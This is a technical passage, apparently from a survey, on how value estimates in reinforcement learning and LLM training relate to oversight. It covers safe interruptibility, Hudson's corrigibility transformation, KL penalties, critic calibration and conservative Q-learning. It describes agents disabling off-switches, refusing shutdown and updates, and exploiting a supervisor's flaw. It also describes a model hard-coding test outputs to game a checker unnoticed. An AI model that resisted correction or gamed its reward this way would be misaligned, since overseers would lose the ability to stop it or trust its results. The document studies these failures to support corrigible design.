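Q-learning gives exploiting in reality a value of 3, because it updates that entry only when the agent really exploits the flaw. This sometimes happened during training because the agents acted at random one time in ten. On about one visit in 15, the simulated agent chose another action and the supervisor let the real agent go ahead. On the other visits, the −3 went into the entry for aborting. Both entries are correct, but the table doesn't record how often a choice to exploit turns into an abort.

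From these entries, a Q-learning agent estimates the value of choosing reality at the first choice as 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but the real average is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. The last column below gives the average result for an agent that tries to exploit the flaw in both places.

| Choice | Q-learning and Virtual SARSA | Empirical SARSA | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to reality | 2.8 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
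| Go to the simulation | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploit in reality | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Exploit in the simulation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Empirical SARSA is accurate at the first choice because its update uses the action the agent executes next, which in reality is the forced abort. It therefore chooses the simulation. In reality, however, the episode ends after one action, so no next action enters the update for exploiting, and its entry contains only the immediate reward of 3.

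An overseer watching the estimates would get no warning from either agent. The Q-learning agent's estimate rises from 2.8 to 3 as it enters reality, just before the supervisor stops it. The Empirical SARSA agent's estimate is correct at the start, at 0.6. If the agent enters reality by accident, its estimate jumps to 3, and it then receives −3.

Completing the task in both places would average 1.8, and the supervisor would allow it. None of the three rules finds this policy, because in both places the estimate for exploiting is 1 higher than the estimate for completing.

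Langlois and Everitt trained agents with each rule 100 times, for 10 million steps per run, and every run ended with the policies described here. At first, all the agents completed the task in reality, for a reward close to 2, because of how the program broke ties. Further training reduced the reward to close to −3 for Q-learning and Virtual SARSA and to about 1 for Empirical SARSA. A method that searched directly for the policy with the highest total reward adapted its behaviour to the supervisor and earned more. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual SARSA may still be preferable, since their agents exploit the flaw openly and so reveal it to the overseer.

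### Off-switches and whisky

Ignoring modifications is useful when they come from an overseer but harmful when they come from damage. In another puzzle from Leike and colleagues, a gold coin is worth 50 and a flask of whisky on the way is worth 5. After drinking the whisky, the agent acts at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky with Q-learning updates and avoided it with SARSA updates. Q-learning estimates values as if the agent will walk straight to the gold after drinking, so the whisky appears to add 5. When Rainbow learned from three steps at a time, it quickly began to avoid the flask, because its estimates then included the random steps.

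Langlois and Everitt tested their three rules on slightly altered versions of both puzzles.

| Rule | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |

Each rule handled one puzzle correctly and failed the other. Virtual SARSA was less stable in the off-switch puzzle, where some runs fluctuated between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

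A designer who knows which modifications are damage can use Q-learning to solve both puzzles. In the whisky puzzle, the program should record the action the agent chose, so that the stumbling afterwards counts as part of the environment. In the off-switch puzzle, it should record the action the agent executed. The value estimate then accounts for damage but leaves out interruptions. This works only when the modification depends on what the agent chooses in its current state, which isn't true of the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight.

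### Rewarding the agent as if it refused updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025, revised 2026) builds the same assumption into the reward instead of the learning rule. The aim is a corrigible goal, which gives the agent no reason to avoid a shutdown or goal change that people request through designated channels. In a companion post, *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson objects that safe interruptibility depends on an incomplete model of the world. An agent whose model includes itself and the stop signal could work out which actions lead to being stopped. Hudson's method is meant to work even for such an agent.

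The method starts from any ordinary goal, with action values Q(s, a), and changes it in four steps:

1. The designer makes the agent care only about its immediate reward, and sets that reward to Q(s, a). The agent then makes the same choices as before, including any that prevent updates.
2. The agent gains the ability to refuse updates at no cost. Each action a now comes in two versions, a₀ (refuse) and a₁ (accept). Spending effort to block a signal is now wasteful, because refusing is free.
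3. Both versions receive the value of refusing, Q(s, a₀), so the agent gains nothing by actually refusing.
4. Accepting earns a small bonus δ, which breaks the tie.

The final reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a₀) if i = 0

Suppose an overseer sends the delivery robot a stop signal on half of its trips along route A. Disabling the signal would reduce the robot's reward by 1, and the bonus is 0.5.

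| Option | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Route A, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Route A, accept | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Disable the signal, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the signal, accept | 8 | 8.5 |

The robot takes route A and accepts stops. It gets the bonus whether or not a signal arrives, so it has no reason to cause one. The estimate behind its reward is 9, which would be correct if it refused to stop. Because it accepts stops, its deliveries are worth 4.5 on average.

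Hudson's robot can have an exact estimate of how often people stop it. A separate output head of its critic estimates the value the robot would get if it refused to stop. The robot really can refuse, so its trips can test this estimate. Hudson explains that some refusals must happen during training to keep the estimate accurate, but expects that they can become ever rarer. When no stop signal arrives, accepting and refusing have the same outcome, so one trip can train the estimates for both.

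The critic can therefore also learn the value of accepting, 4.5, which is closer to a forecast of what will happen. This estimate is still incomplete because it assumes that the robot accepts now and refuses every later update. If route A had a second stop signal further on, the estimate would leave out the value lost by accepting it.

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles on its way to a goal, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile was a designated shutdown channel, which the agent could refuse, and the other was not. Each tile had a button that disabled it. The intended behaviour was to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the other. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. These are the results when both tiles were active at the start:

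| Agent | Reached the goal | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 85.9% | 6.3% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 85.9% | 9.4% |
| Unable to refuse | 48.4% | 0% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 10.9% | 89.1% |

The agent that could not refuse instead disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs by pressing the tile's button. When the tile was already off, the transformed agent reached the goal every time.

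A perfect critic for the transformed agent predicts the reward for reaching the goal as if the agent refused shutdown. Once the agent has disabled the undesignated tile, a shutdown signal arrives 90% of the time and the agent accepts it, so the agent collects that reward only 10% of the time. The critic's estimate is therefore about ten times too high, however far away the goal is.

In the second gridworld, agents earned 1 for each piece of fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted 95% to 98% of updates, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for the standard agent. An agent that could not refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit, so it also picked less ripe fruit. A large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful,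 but the acceptance rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

With a medium amount of fruit, the standard agent picked about 24 pieces in 32 steps. The transformed agent picked about 2.5 before an update replaced its policy. The transformed agent's critic predicts that the agent will keep picking every kind of fruit, as the standard agent does.

Hudson also found that language models instructed to follow a transformed goal made far fewer attempts to avoid monitoring.

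A commenter on the post questioned whether the method suits current systems, since most of them learn a policy directly and the method needs good estimates of what would happen without updates. Getting those estimates could take many trials with an agent that refuses updates. Hudson replied that a critic can be added to such a system, and that a pretrained model would shorten the training. A critic could also have an incentive to influence the action it is supposed to predict, and Hudson suggests having two critics compete to remove that incentive.

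### Why the forecast disappears along with the motive

The different methods all leave interruptions out for the same reason. If an agent chooses actions by comparing their estimated values, and a higher chance of being stopped lowers an action's estimate, the agent has a reason to choose a different action or prevent the stop. To remove that reason, the estimates must stay the same when the chance of a stop changes, so an overseer cannot use them to learn how likely a stop is.

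Designers can still keep the forecast as a separate number that the agent does not use to choose actions. In Simulation-Oversight, the overseer could learn to expect −3 instead of 3 from a count of how often the choice to exploit ended in an abort. Such a number is safe only as long as it does not affect the agent's choices, because feeding it back into the reward would again give the agent a reason to avoid the supervisor.

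Sometimes the agent itself needs a forecast that includes interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an overseer who shuts a robot down at 2 a.m. every night. The robot should not resist, but it should prepare so that the shutdown does little harm to its work. Suppose a Q-learning delivery robot leaves these shutdowns out of its estimate. At 1:50 it still values route A, a 20-minute trip, at 9, so it sets off and is shut down halfway with the parcel on board. Orseau and Armstrong leave this problem open and suggest that it may need an entirely different approach.

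## KL penalties and the value head in language-model training

Developers often train language models with a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for writing text that a reference model would be unlikely to write. If the penalty is part of the reward, a perfect value estimate equals the expected task reward minus the expected future KL penalty. This estimate is too low as a forecast of task reward, whereas leaving interruptions out of a value estimate usually makes it too high.

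### From prompt to reward

A language model generates text one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. The task reward usually arrives only at the end of the response, from either a reward model (a network that predicts which responses people prefer) or a checker (a program that tests whether an answer is correct).

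Both can give high scores to bad responses, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move toward such responses. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard objective:

E[R] − β · KL(π‖ρ)

Here ρ is the reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. KL(π‖ρ) is the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over the model's responses y. This logarithm is a sum over tokens, so a training program can apply the penalty to each token separately. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.4, the logarithm is 0.69, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.07.

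Like other added terms, the KL penalty changes what the critic predicts only if it is part of the reward. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), the reward combines a KL penalty at every token with the task reward at the final token, and the critic learns to predict the combined return. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalty in the policy's loss instead, so its critic predicts only the task reward. To interpret the critic's estimate, an overseer has to know which design the developers chose.

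Length penalties work in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues describe them as a negative reward at each step, which makes the remaining length part of the value. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the value estimate for an answer with 2,000 tokens to go is 0.2 lower than its expected task reward. Zhou and colleagues mention a 2026 training recipe that excludes length penalties when training the critic.

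### What the value head predicts

In a language model, the value head is an output layer that produces one number at each token, usually on a second copy of the model. PPO trains it to reduce the squared difference between each number and the return that followed. Without discounting or per-token penalties, every position in a response has the same target, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With those targets, the best prediction for a partial answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines the value as the probability of success under the current policy.

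With a reward model, the value head predicts an average score. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the reward model as a fixed proxy for quality, while the critic must keep adjusting as the policy changes.

When the reward includes KL charges, the value of a partial response s is

V(s) = E[R | s] − β · E[sum of the remaining log-ratios | s]

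As with penalties for harm, the value estimate includes only future KL penalties. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of a correct answer, β is 0.01 and the remaining log-ratios add up to 20 on average. The estimate is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the chance of success stays the same while the model writes, the estimate rises to nearly 0.6 just before the final answer. An overseer would mistake this rise for growing confidence, when only the remaining penalty has changed.

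Two critics can also disagree about the same outcome. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, trained one model to write a program that guides an agent and another to do tasks under that program. Both models receive the same task reward, but each has its own critic, which predicts that reward minus its model's KL penalty. If the pair succeeds 70% of the time and the expected penalties are 0.02 and 0.15, perfect critics output 0.68 and 0.55.

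The choice of training data can change the prediction too. Developers sometimes discard responses that hit the length limit, because their rewards are noisy. Zhou and colleagues show that a critic trained only on the remaining responses predicts the reward given that the response finishes. If half of all responses finish, and 90% of those are correct, the critic outputs 0.9. The average over all responses is only 0.45 when correct responses earn 1 and all others earn 0. When the researchers also dropped unfinished responses from the policy's updates, the policy had no direct incentive to finish. In a coding experiment, the average score among finished responses rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%.

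Many language models have no value head. GRPO instead samples several responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If five of eight responses succeed, the average is 0.625, which estimates the chance of success for that prompt but not for a half-written response. Roitman gives three reasons for dropping the critic: a separate one doubles the memory needed, its predictions for partial text are often wrong, and its early errors destabilise training.

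*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 among the systems trained without a critic. It adds that developers who do train a critic discard it afterwards. An overseer of a finished model may therefore have only the model's own statements about its chances of success, which a later section covers.

Critics remain useful for long tasks. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that works in a computer terminal, sometimes for 300 turns or more. GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, which is common on hard tasks, and it must wait for the slowest attempt in each group. The agent solved 51.7% of benchmark tasks at steps 10 and 20 with GRPO. In the main PPO run, it solved 56.2% at step 10 and 64.0% at step 110.

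### The best value under a KL penalty

For a model that has learned perfectly, the value has a closed form. Let r(y) be the reward for response y, and define

Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). The policy π* starts from the reference and shifts probability toward responses with high rewards. Taking logarithms in the second line and rearranging gives

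r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z

Now take any policy π and substitute this expression for r into its objective. The terms in ρ cancel:

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))] = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two policies are identical. The highest possible value is therefore β log Z, and only π* reaches it. But the value of π* is also, by definition, its expected reward minus its KL cost, so

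V* = β log E_ρ[exp(r/β)] = E_π*[r] − β · KL(π*‖ρ)

In the delivery example, route A is worth 9 and route B is worth 8. Suppose the reference policy picks each route half the time and β = 1. Then Z = (e⁹ + e⁸)/2, and its logarithm is 8.62. The best policy takes route A with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁸) = 0.73, so its expected task reward is 0.73 × 9 + 0.27 × 8 = 8.73. The KL penalty is 0.11, which is the difference between the expected task reward and log Z.

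The penalty makes the robot deliver less often, which lowers the actual task value from 9 to 8.73. It also lowers the estimate by a further 0.11, and only this further drop is a distortion.

| Reference policy | β | Estimate | Task value | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A half the time, otherwise route B | 0.1 | 8.93 | 9.00 | 0.07 |
| Route A half the time, otherwise route B | 1 | 8.62 | 8.73 | 0.11 |
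| Route A half the time, otherwise route B | 10 | 8.51 | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| Route A once in 1,000 trips, otherwise stays at the depot | 1 | 2.21 | 8.01 | 5.80 |

A higher β does not always mean a larger gap. At β = 10 the robot's policy stays very close to the reference, so its KL penalty is small. The best policy's penalty also can't exceed the reward it gains over the reference, because otherwise the reference, which has no penalty, would have a higher value. In the first three rows that gain is at most 0.5.

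The gap becomes large when the reward favours something the reference almost never does. In the last row, the trained robot takes route A on 89% of trips and delivers 80% of its parcels, but dividing its estimate by ten gives 22%. The same gap arises when a language model learns a skill that its reference lacked.

Long responses increase the total KL penalty because it accumulates over tokens. Chu uses a β of only 0.004, but an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token still adds up to 100 over 5,000 tokens, which gives a penalty of 0.4. With a reward of 0 or 1, that would lower the value estimate for a response with an 80% chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4. Partway through training, a model's penalty may exceed its gain in reward, since the limit above applies only to the best policy.

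### Changing the units

Even without a KL penalty, the same value estimate can imply different chances of success in runs with different rewards. Zhou and colleagues trained on a set of maths problems with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of critics for language models, used the same problems with rewards of 1 and 0. An estimate of 0.5 means a 75% chance of success in the first case and 50% in the second.

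This conversion is easy if the overseer knows both scales, but some rewards have no single conversion. Yang and colleagues gave their agent 1/20 for each automatic check its work passed. An agent that passes all four checks on a small task earns 0.2, while one that passes ten of 20 on a larger task earns 0.5, so the larger task has the higher value even though it is unsolved.

Normalization makes the scale depend on the data. The usual form subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

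r′ = (r − m)/σ

Suppose two runs use the same reward model. Scores have an average (m) of 2 and a standard deviation (σ) of 2 in the first run, and an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 in the second. An estimate of 1 then stands for a raw score of 4 in the first run and 6 in the second. If the program keeps updating m and σ, the raw score that an estimate of 1 stands for also changes within a run.

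Dividing the reward changes the trade-off with the KL penalty as well. Ignoring the constant m,

r/σ − β · KL = (1/σ) · (r − σβ · KL)

With σ = 2, the penalty per unit of KL is twice as large when measured in raw reward, so two runs with the same β can train toward different objectives.

Yang and colleagues kept their divisor fixed at 20 because dividing by the largest score in each batch would have let one extreme result rescale all the others, shifting the critic's target from step to step. Wu and colleagues normalize only their critics' training targets, separately for each model, and convert the predictions back before using them. This helps the critics learn without changing the units of their estimates.

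Clipping replaces rewards beyond a limit with the limit, which loses information that no conversion can restore. Suppose one kind of response always scores 3, and another scores 0 or 8 with equal probability. Their averages are 3 and 4. With a ceiling of 3, the averages become 3 and 1.5, so the ranking reverses.

Value clipping discourages the critic's prediction from moving too far in one round of updates. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* and Yang and colleagues both set the limit at 0.2. Clipping can slow the critic's learning, but it doesn't change the critic's training target.

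### How accurate these critics are

Researchers often score critics by explained variance. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, define it as

EV = 1 − Var(G − V̂)/Var(G)

where G is the return that followed. A perfect forecast of every return scores 1, and a critic that always outputs the same number scores 0. A negative score means the critic adds more noise than information. In a box-pushing puzzle, PPO's critic was less accurate than a constant for about the first 150 training steps.

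The measure doesn't detect a constant error in the estimates, which matters to an overseer. Adding 0.3 to every estimate leaves both variances unchanged, so a critic can have a high score while all its forecasts are too high.

*Start Classifying* tested forecasts against measured success rates. The researchers took partial answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and had the model continue each one 256 times. An ordinary critic, trained on squared error, overrated answers that were likely to fail and underrated those likely to succeed. This pull toward the middle makes the critic least reliable at the extremes, including the likely failures that an overseer most needs to be warned about.

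The study's alternative, a categorical critic, spreads its prediction over 101 possible values and outputs their average. Its Brier score, which measures squared error, was 19.4% lower. The improvement was largest for answers with less than a 50% chance of success, where the score fell from 0.296 to 0.121. The worst calibration gap in any group of predictions fell from 0.419 to 0.302, which is still about the difference between a 40% chance and a 70% one.

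The categorical critic was better calibrated than the ordinary critic but separated right responses from wrong ones less well. The reported advantages, which equal the reward minus the estimate, imply that its estimates averaged 0.54 on right responses and 0.47 on wrong ones, compared with 0.77 and 0.60 for the ordinary critic.

Li and colleagues found the opposite combination, good ranking with poor calibration. They tested nine checkpoints of one critic on maths problems. The last checkpoint gave a correct response a higher estimate than an incorrect one 96.5% of the time. But the best cut-off for predicting success ranged from 0.462 to 1.082 across the checkpoints, so an estimate of 0.8 could predict success at one stage of training and failure at another.

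Much of the ranking ability came from recognising hard problems. After 256 tokens, the critic the researchers chose for further use already ranked responses to different problems well, but its ranking of attempts at the same problem was close to chance, improving to 84% after 4,096 tokens. The critic also gave lower scores to longer responses, even among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome. When they used its raw output as the reward, the policy exploited this bias and cut its response length by 73% within 100 steps.

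Critics are even worse at showing where an answer goes wrong. In the *TPPO* study, Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic's estimates moved in the right direction between points in a response. They did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one response, the estimate rose by 0.04 after a false claim that lowered the chance of success by 0.99. In a separate comparison, a critic designed to track such changes was right only 52.7% of the time.

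*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that estimates failed to drop at the step containing the error. *Start Classifying* gives one example where the categorical critic's estimate did collapse as the reasoning went wrong, but a single example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Accurate forecasts of the wrong reward

A critic can improve without the agent doing any better. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times. The critic's explained variance rose from −39 to +0.11, but the reward stayed flat. They concluded that the critic learns whatever return the reward function assigns. If a hard task gives zero for every incomplete attempt, a better critic predicts that zero more accurately but still can't identify which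 attempt came closest to succeeding.

Their larger model performed best when explained variance was highest, so accurate critics may still help. But high explained variance alone is weak evidence of a good policy. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, a categorical critic's explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed.

For the same reason, an accurate critic gives no warning when a model exploits its reward. Suppose a checker runs three tests on each program a model writes, and the model learns to hard-code the expected outputs. Its programs now pass 95% of the time, but only 10% of them work. The first time this trick succeeds, the critic might estimate 0.4 when the reward is 1, an error of +0.6. A real improvement in programming would produce the same error. With more training the estimate rises to 0.95, which matches the checker's pass rate exactly, so the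 0.85 by which it exceeds the share of working programs is entirely an objective gap.

A KL penalty may help reveal the exploit. If the reference model rarely hard-codes outputs, hard-coding them incurs a large KL penalty, which lowers the combined estimate of reward and penalty. An overseer who tracks the penalty separately could notice it rise, but it also rises when the model learns a legitimate new skill.

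Evidence of exploitation therefore has to come from outside the critic. In their 27-billion-parameter runs, Yang and colleagues noticed turn counts growing because agents were prolonging their work to pass more checks. Their main defence is to have another language model audit the tasks before training and reject those with leaked tests, shortcuts or checks too weak to confirm that the agent met the goal.

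## Deliberately pessimistic estimates and ordinary estimation error

Value estimates tend to be too high even when nobody has modified the reward. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate often picks one whose estimate is too high by chance. To counter this, designers can deliberately lower the estimates for actions the agent has little data on. This pessimism steers the agent away from those actions, but the lowered estimates can be much further from the truth than the originals.

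### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose two routes are both worth 8, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. Each estimate is correct on average, but the higher of the two averages 8.5, because it is 9 three-quarters of the time and 7 only when both are too low. With ten such routes, the highest estimate is almost always 9.

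Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where people rank options by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they choose. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. If one route is worth 8 and the other 5, errors of 1 can't change the robot's choice, and the estimate for the chosen route is correct on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, but the disappointment still shrank as the true values moved apart.

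Bootstrapping can make overestimation worse. Q-learning learns from the highest estimate in the next state, so the excess passes back to earlier states. Suppose a trip worth 8 includes ten junctions, each with two equally good turns, and the critic's estimate for each turn is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. Taking the higher estimate adds 0.5 on average at each junction, so the estimate at the depot averages 13, although a delivery can never earn more than 10.

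One remedy is to use two independent sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to value it. When both routes are worth 8, the second estimate for the chosen route averages 8, because its errors had no influence on the choice. If the routes are worth 9 and 8 and the robot picks the worse one a quarter of the time, the estimate averages 8.75. This is below the better route's value but equals the robot's average return from choosing this way. Double Q-learning applies this idea with two tables of estimates. The method works less well if both sets are learned from the same trips, because they then share some errors.

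*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's own remedy was hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls noisy estimates toward the average of similar options.

### Lower bounds from several critics

Many designers train several critics, called an ensemble, and use a low value from the range of their predictions. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) trains two critics and uses the lower prediction as the training target. If a route is worth 8 and each critic is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other, the lower prediction averages 7.5. This underestimate is the opposite of the bias from taking the maximum.

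With more critics, a designer can average their estimates and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose the estimates average 9 for route A and 8 for route B, and both averages are correct. The estimates vary more for route A, which the robot has rarely driven.

| Route | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Average minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.5 | 6 |
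| B | 8 | 0.5 | 7 |

The penalty changes the ranking of the routes, which a constant shift would not do, so the robot now takes route B. It gives up one delivery in ten to avoid a route that might be much worse than it looks. But dividing the new estimates by ten gives 60% for route A and 70% for route B, when the robot would complete 90% and 80% of its deliveries.

The lower bound also changes with experience. If more trips reduce the standard deviation for route A from 1.5 to 0.3, its bound rises from 6 to 8.4, although the road is no safer. An overseer cannot work out the average of 9 from the bound alone, but can see it if the average and standard deviation are reported separately.

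The standard deviation measures how much the critics' estimates vary, which may differ from how wrong they are. If all the critics were trained on the same misleading trips, their estimates can be close together but wrong, and the penalty will then be close to zero.

### An agent that plans for the worst and asks for help

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that is pessimistic about the world itself. It assigns probabilities to many possible models of its environment. Starting with the most probable, it collects models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

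Suppose the delivery robot considers three models.

| World-model | Probability | Value of route A | Value of route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal roads | 90% | 9 | 8 |
| Bridge on route A often closed | 7% | 3 | 7 |
| Disaster on route A | 3% | 0 | 8 |

Weighted by probability, route A is worth about 8.3 and route B about 7.9. With β = 0.95, the robot considers only the first two models. The worst case is 3 for route A and 7 for route B, so the robot takes route B and estimates a value of 7. With β = 0.98, it considers all three models, and its estimate for route A falls to 0. These estimates are correct for the worst world the robot considers, so the distortion is a policy-and-world gap.

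A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave theirs a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is 0. If the robot draws normal roads and a mentor who takes route A, the mentor's value is 9 and the robot's worst-case value is 7, so the robot defers whenever the random amount is below 2.

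Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if its designers cannot describe the event. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, no observation can make this model less likely relative to the true one. If the model is on the agent's list, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers.

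The guarantee requires a high β. If the agent initially gives the disaster model a probability of 1%, β = 0.9999 keeps the chance of causing the event below 1%, while β = 0.95 guarantees nothing. The event must also be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

With experience, the models on the list come to predict the results of the agent's usual behaviour accurately, so its value estimate for that behaviour becomes accurate too. Its estimates for untried actions, including harmless ones, can stay at 0 forever. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for complex environments, and their performance results hold only in the limit.

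### Conservative Q-learning

Practical forms of pessimism come mostly from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions. An offline agent cannot try an overrated action and discover its mistake, as an agent that can act eventually would, so it keeps choosing actions with high estimates that no data support.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the critic's loss that lowers the estimates of actions the agent would choose and raises those of recorded actions:

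α · (E_π[Q] − E_D[Q]) + ½ · E_D[(Q − y)²]

Here E_π averages over the agent's choices in recorded states, E_D averages over the recorded choices, y is the usual training target, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. For a table of values, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y − α · (π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1)

where π_D(a|s) is the share of recorded decisions in state s that chose action a. An action's estimate falls if the agent chooses it more often than the data do, and rises if the agent chooses it less often.

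Suppose human drivers took route A on 20% of recorded trips, the robot always takes it, and α is 0.5.

| Route | Share of recorded trips | True value | Conservative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 9 | 9 − 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 7 |
| B | 80% | 8 | 8 − 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 8.5 |

Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, the average estimate over the agent's own choices is no higher than the true value in any recorded state. In this example, the robot always takes route A, and its estimate of 7 is below the true value of 9. The result does not cover each action separately, and the estimate for route B is above its true value. Without the term that raises the estimates for recorded actions, the bound holds for every action, but the estimates are lower than they need to be. The required α depends on sampling error, so it shrinks as the amount of data grows.

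An overseer can read such a bound as "at least 70%" if its conditions hold, but not as a forecast. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the gap as a measure of how far the agent's policy differs from the recorded one, with a gap of zero when the two policies are the same. The gap can grow without limit. If the drivers had taken route A on only 1% of trips, route A's estimate would be 9 − 0.5 × 99 = −40.5, although no trip can earn less than 0.

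Kumar and colleagues reported that their method often obtained two to five times as much reward as earlier methods. An agent trained offline can behave well even when its value estimates are on the wrong scale, because it only has to rank actions.

### How Cal-QL exposed the wrong scale

The scale of the value estimates starts to matter when an agent trained offline begins to learn from its own actions, a stage called online fine-tuning. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this most clearly in *Cal-QL*. They used conservative Q-learning (CQL) to train an agent to pick up an object and place it in a bowl, using camera images. After offline training, its estimates were far below the true returns. When fine-tuning began, the estimates jumped and the success rate fell. The success rate recovered over the same period that the estimates reached the correct range.

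Suppose offline training leaves the delivery robot with an estimate of 3 for route A, which is really worth 9. During fine-tuning, it tries route C, which delivers half the time, and correctly learns that it is worth 5. If the robot has not yet corrected its estimate for route A, route C looks better, so it switches and its delivery rate falls from 90% to 50%. Nakamoto and colleagues call this loss of earlier skill "unlearning".

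Their remedy is to stop lowering an estimate once it reaches the value of a reference policy, usually the policy that produced the data. They call a critic calibrated if, in every recorded state,

E_π[Q(s, a)] ≥ V_ref(s)

where V_ref is the reference policy's true value. In the loss, they replace Q in the term that lowers estimates with max(Q, V_ref). Below V_ref, this maximum no longer depends on Q, so it stops pushing the estimate down.

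If the recorded drivers delivered 60% of their parcels, V_ref is 6. The estimate for route A then stays at about 6 or above, so the robot will not switch to route C, which is worth 5, though it could still switch to a route worth 7.

This condition is much weaker than calibration in the usual sense, which requires estimates to match observed results. An estimate of 6 for route A satisfies the condition but understates the delivery rate by 30 percentage points.

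Nakamoto and colleagues compared methods on 11 robot tasks. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), one of the alternatives, avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions. The scores below are averages out of 100. Regret measures performance lost during fine-tuning, where 1 is the worst.

| Method | Score before fine-tuning | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
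| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. The correction mattered most when the recorded data covered a narrow range of behaviour. With varied data, CQL's estimates were already above the reference value, and the two methods performed about equally well.

The study also splits regret in a way that separates the two kinds of error:

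V* − V_π = (V* − max Q) + (max Q − V_π)

V* is the best possible value and V_π is the value of the agent's current policy. The first bracket is large when estimates are too low, and the second is large when they are too high. After the robot switches to route C, the first bracket is 9 − 5 = 4 and the second is 5 − 5 = 0, so the whole loss comes from excessive pessimism.

### Successors since 2025

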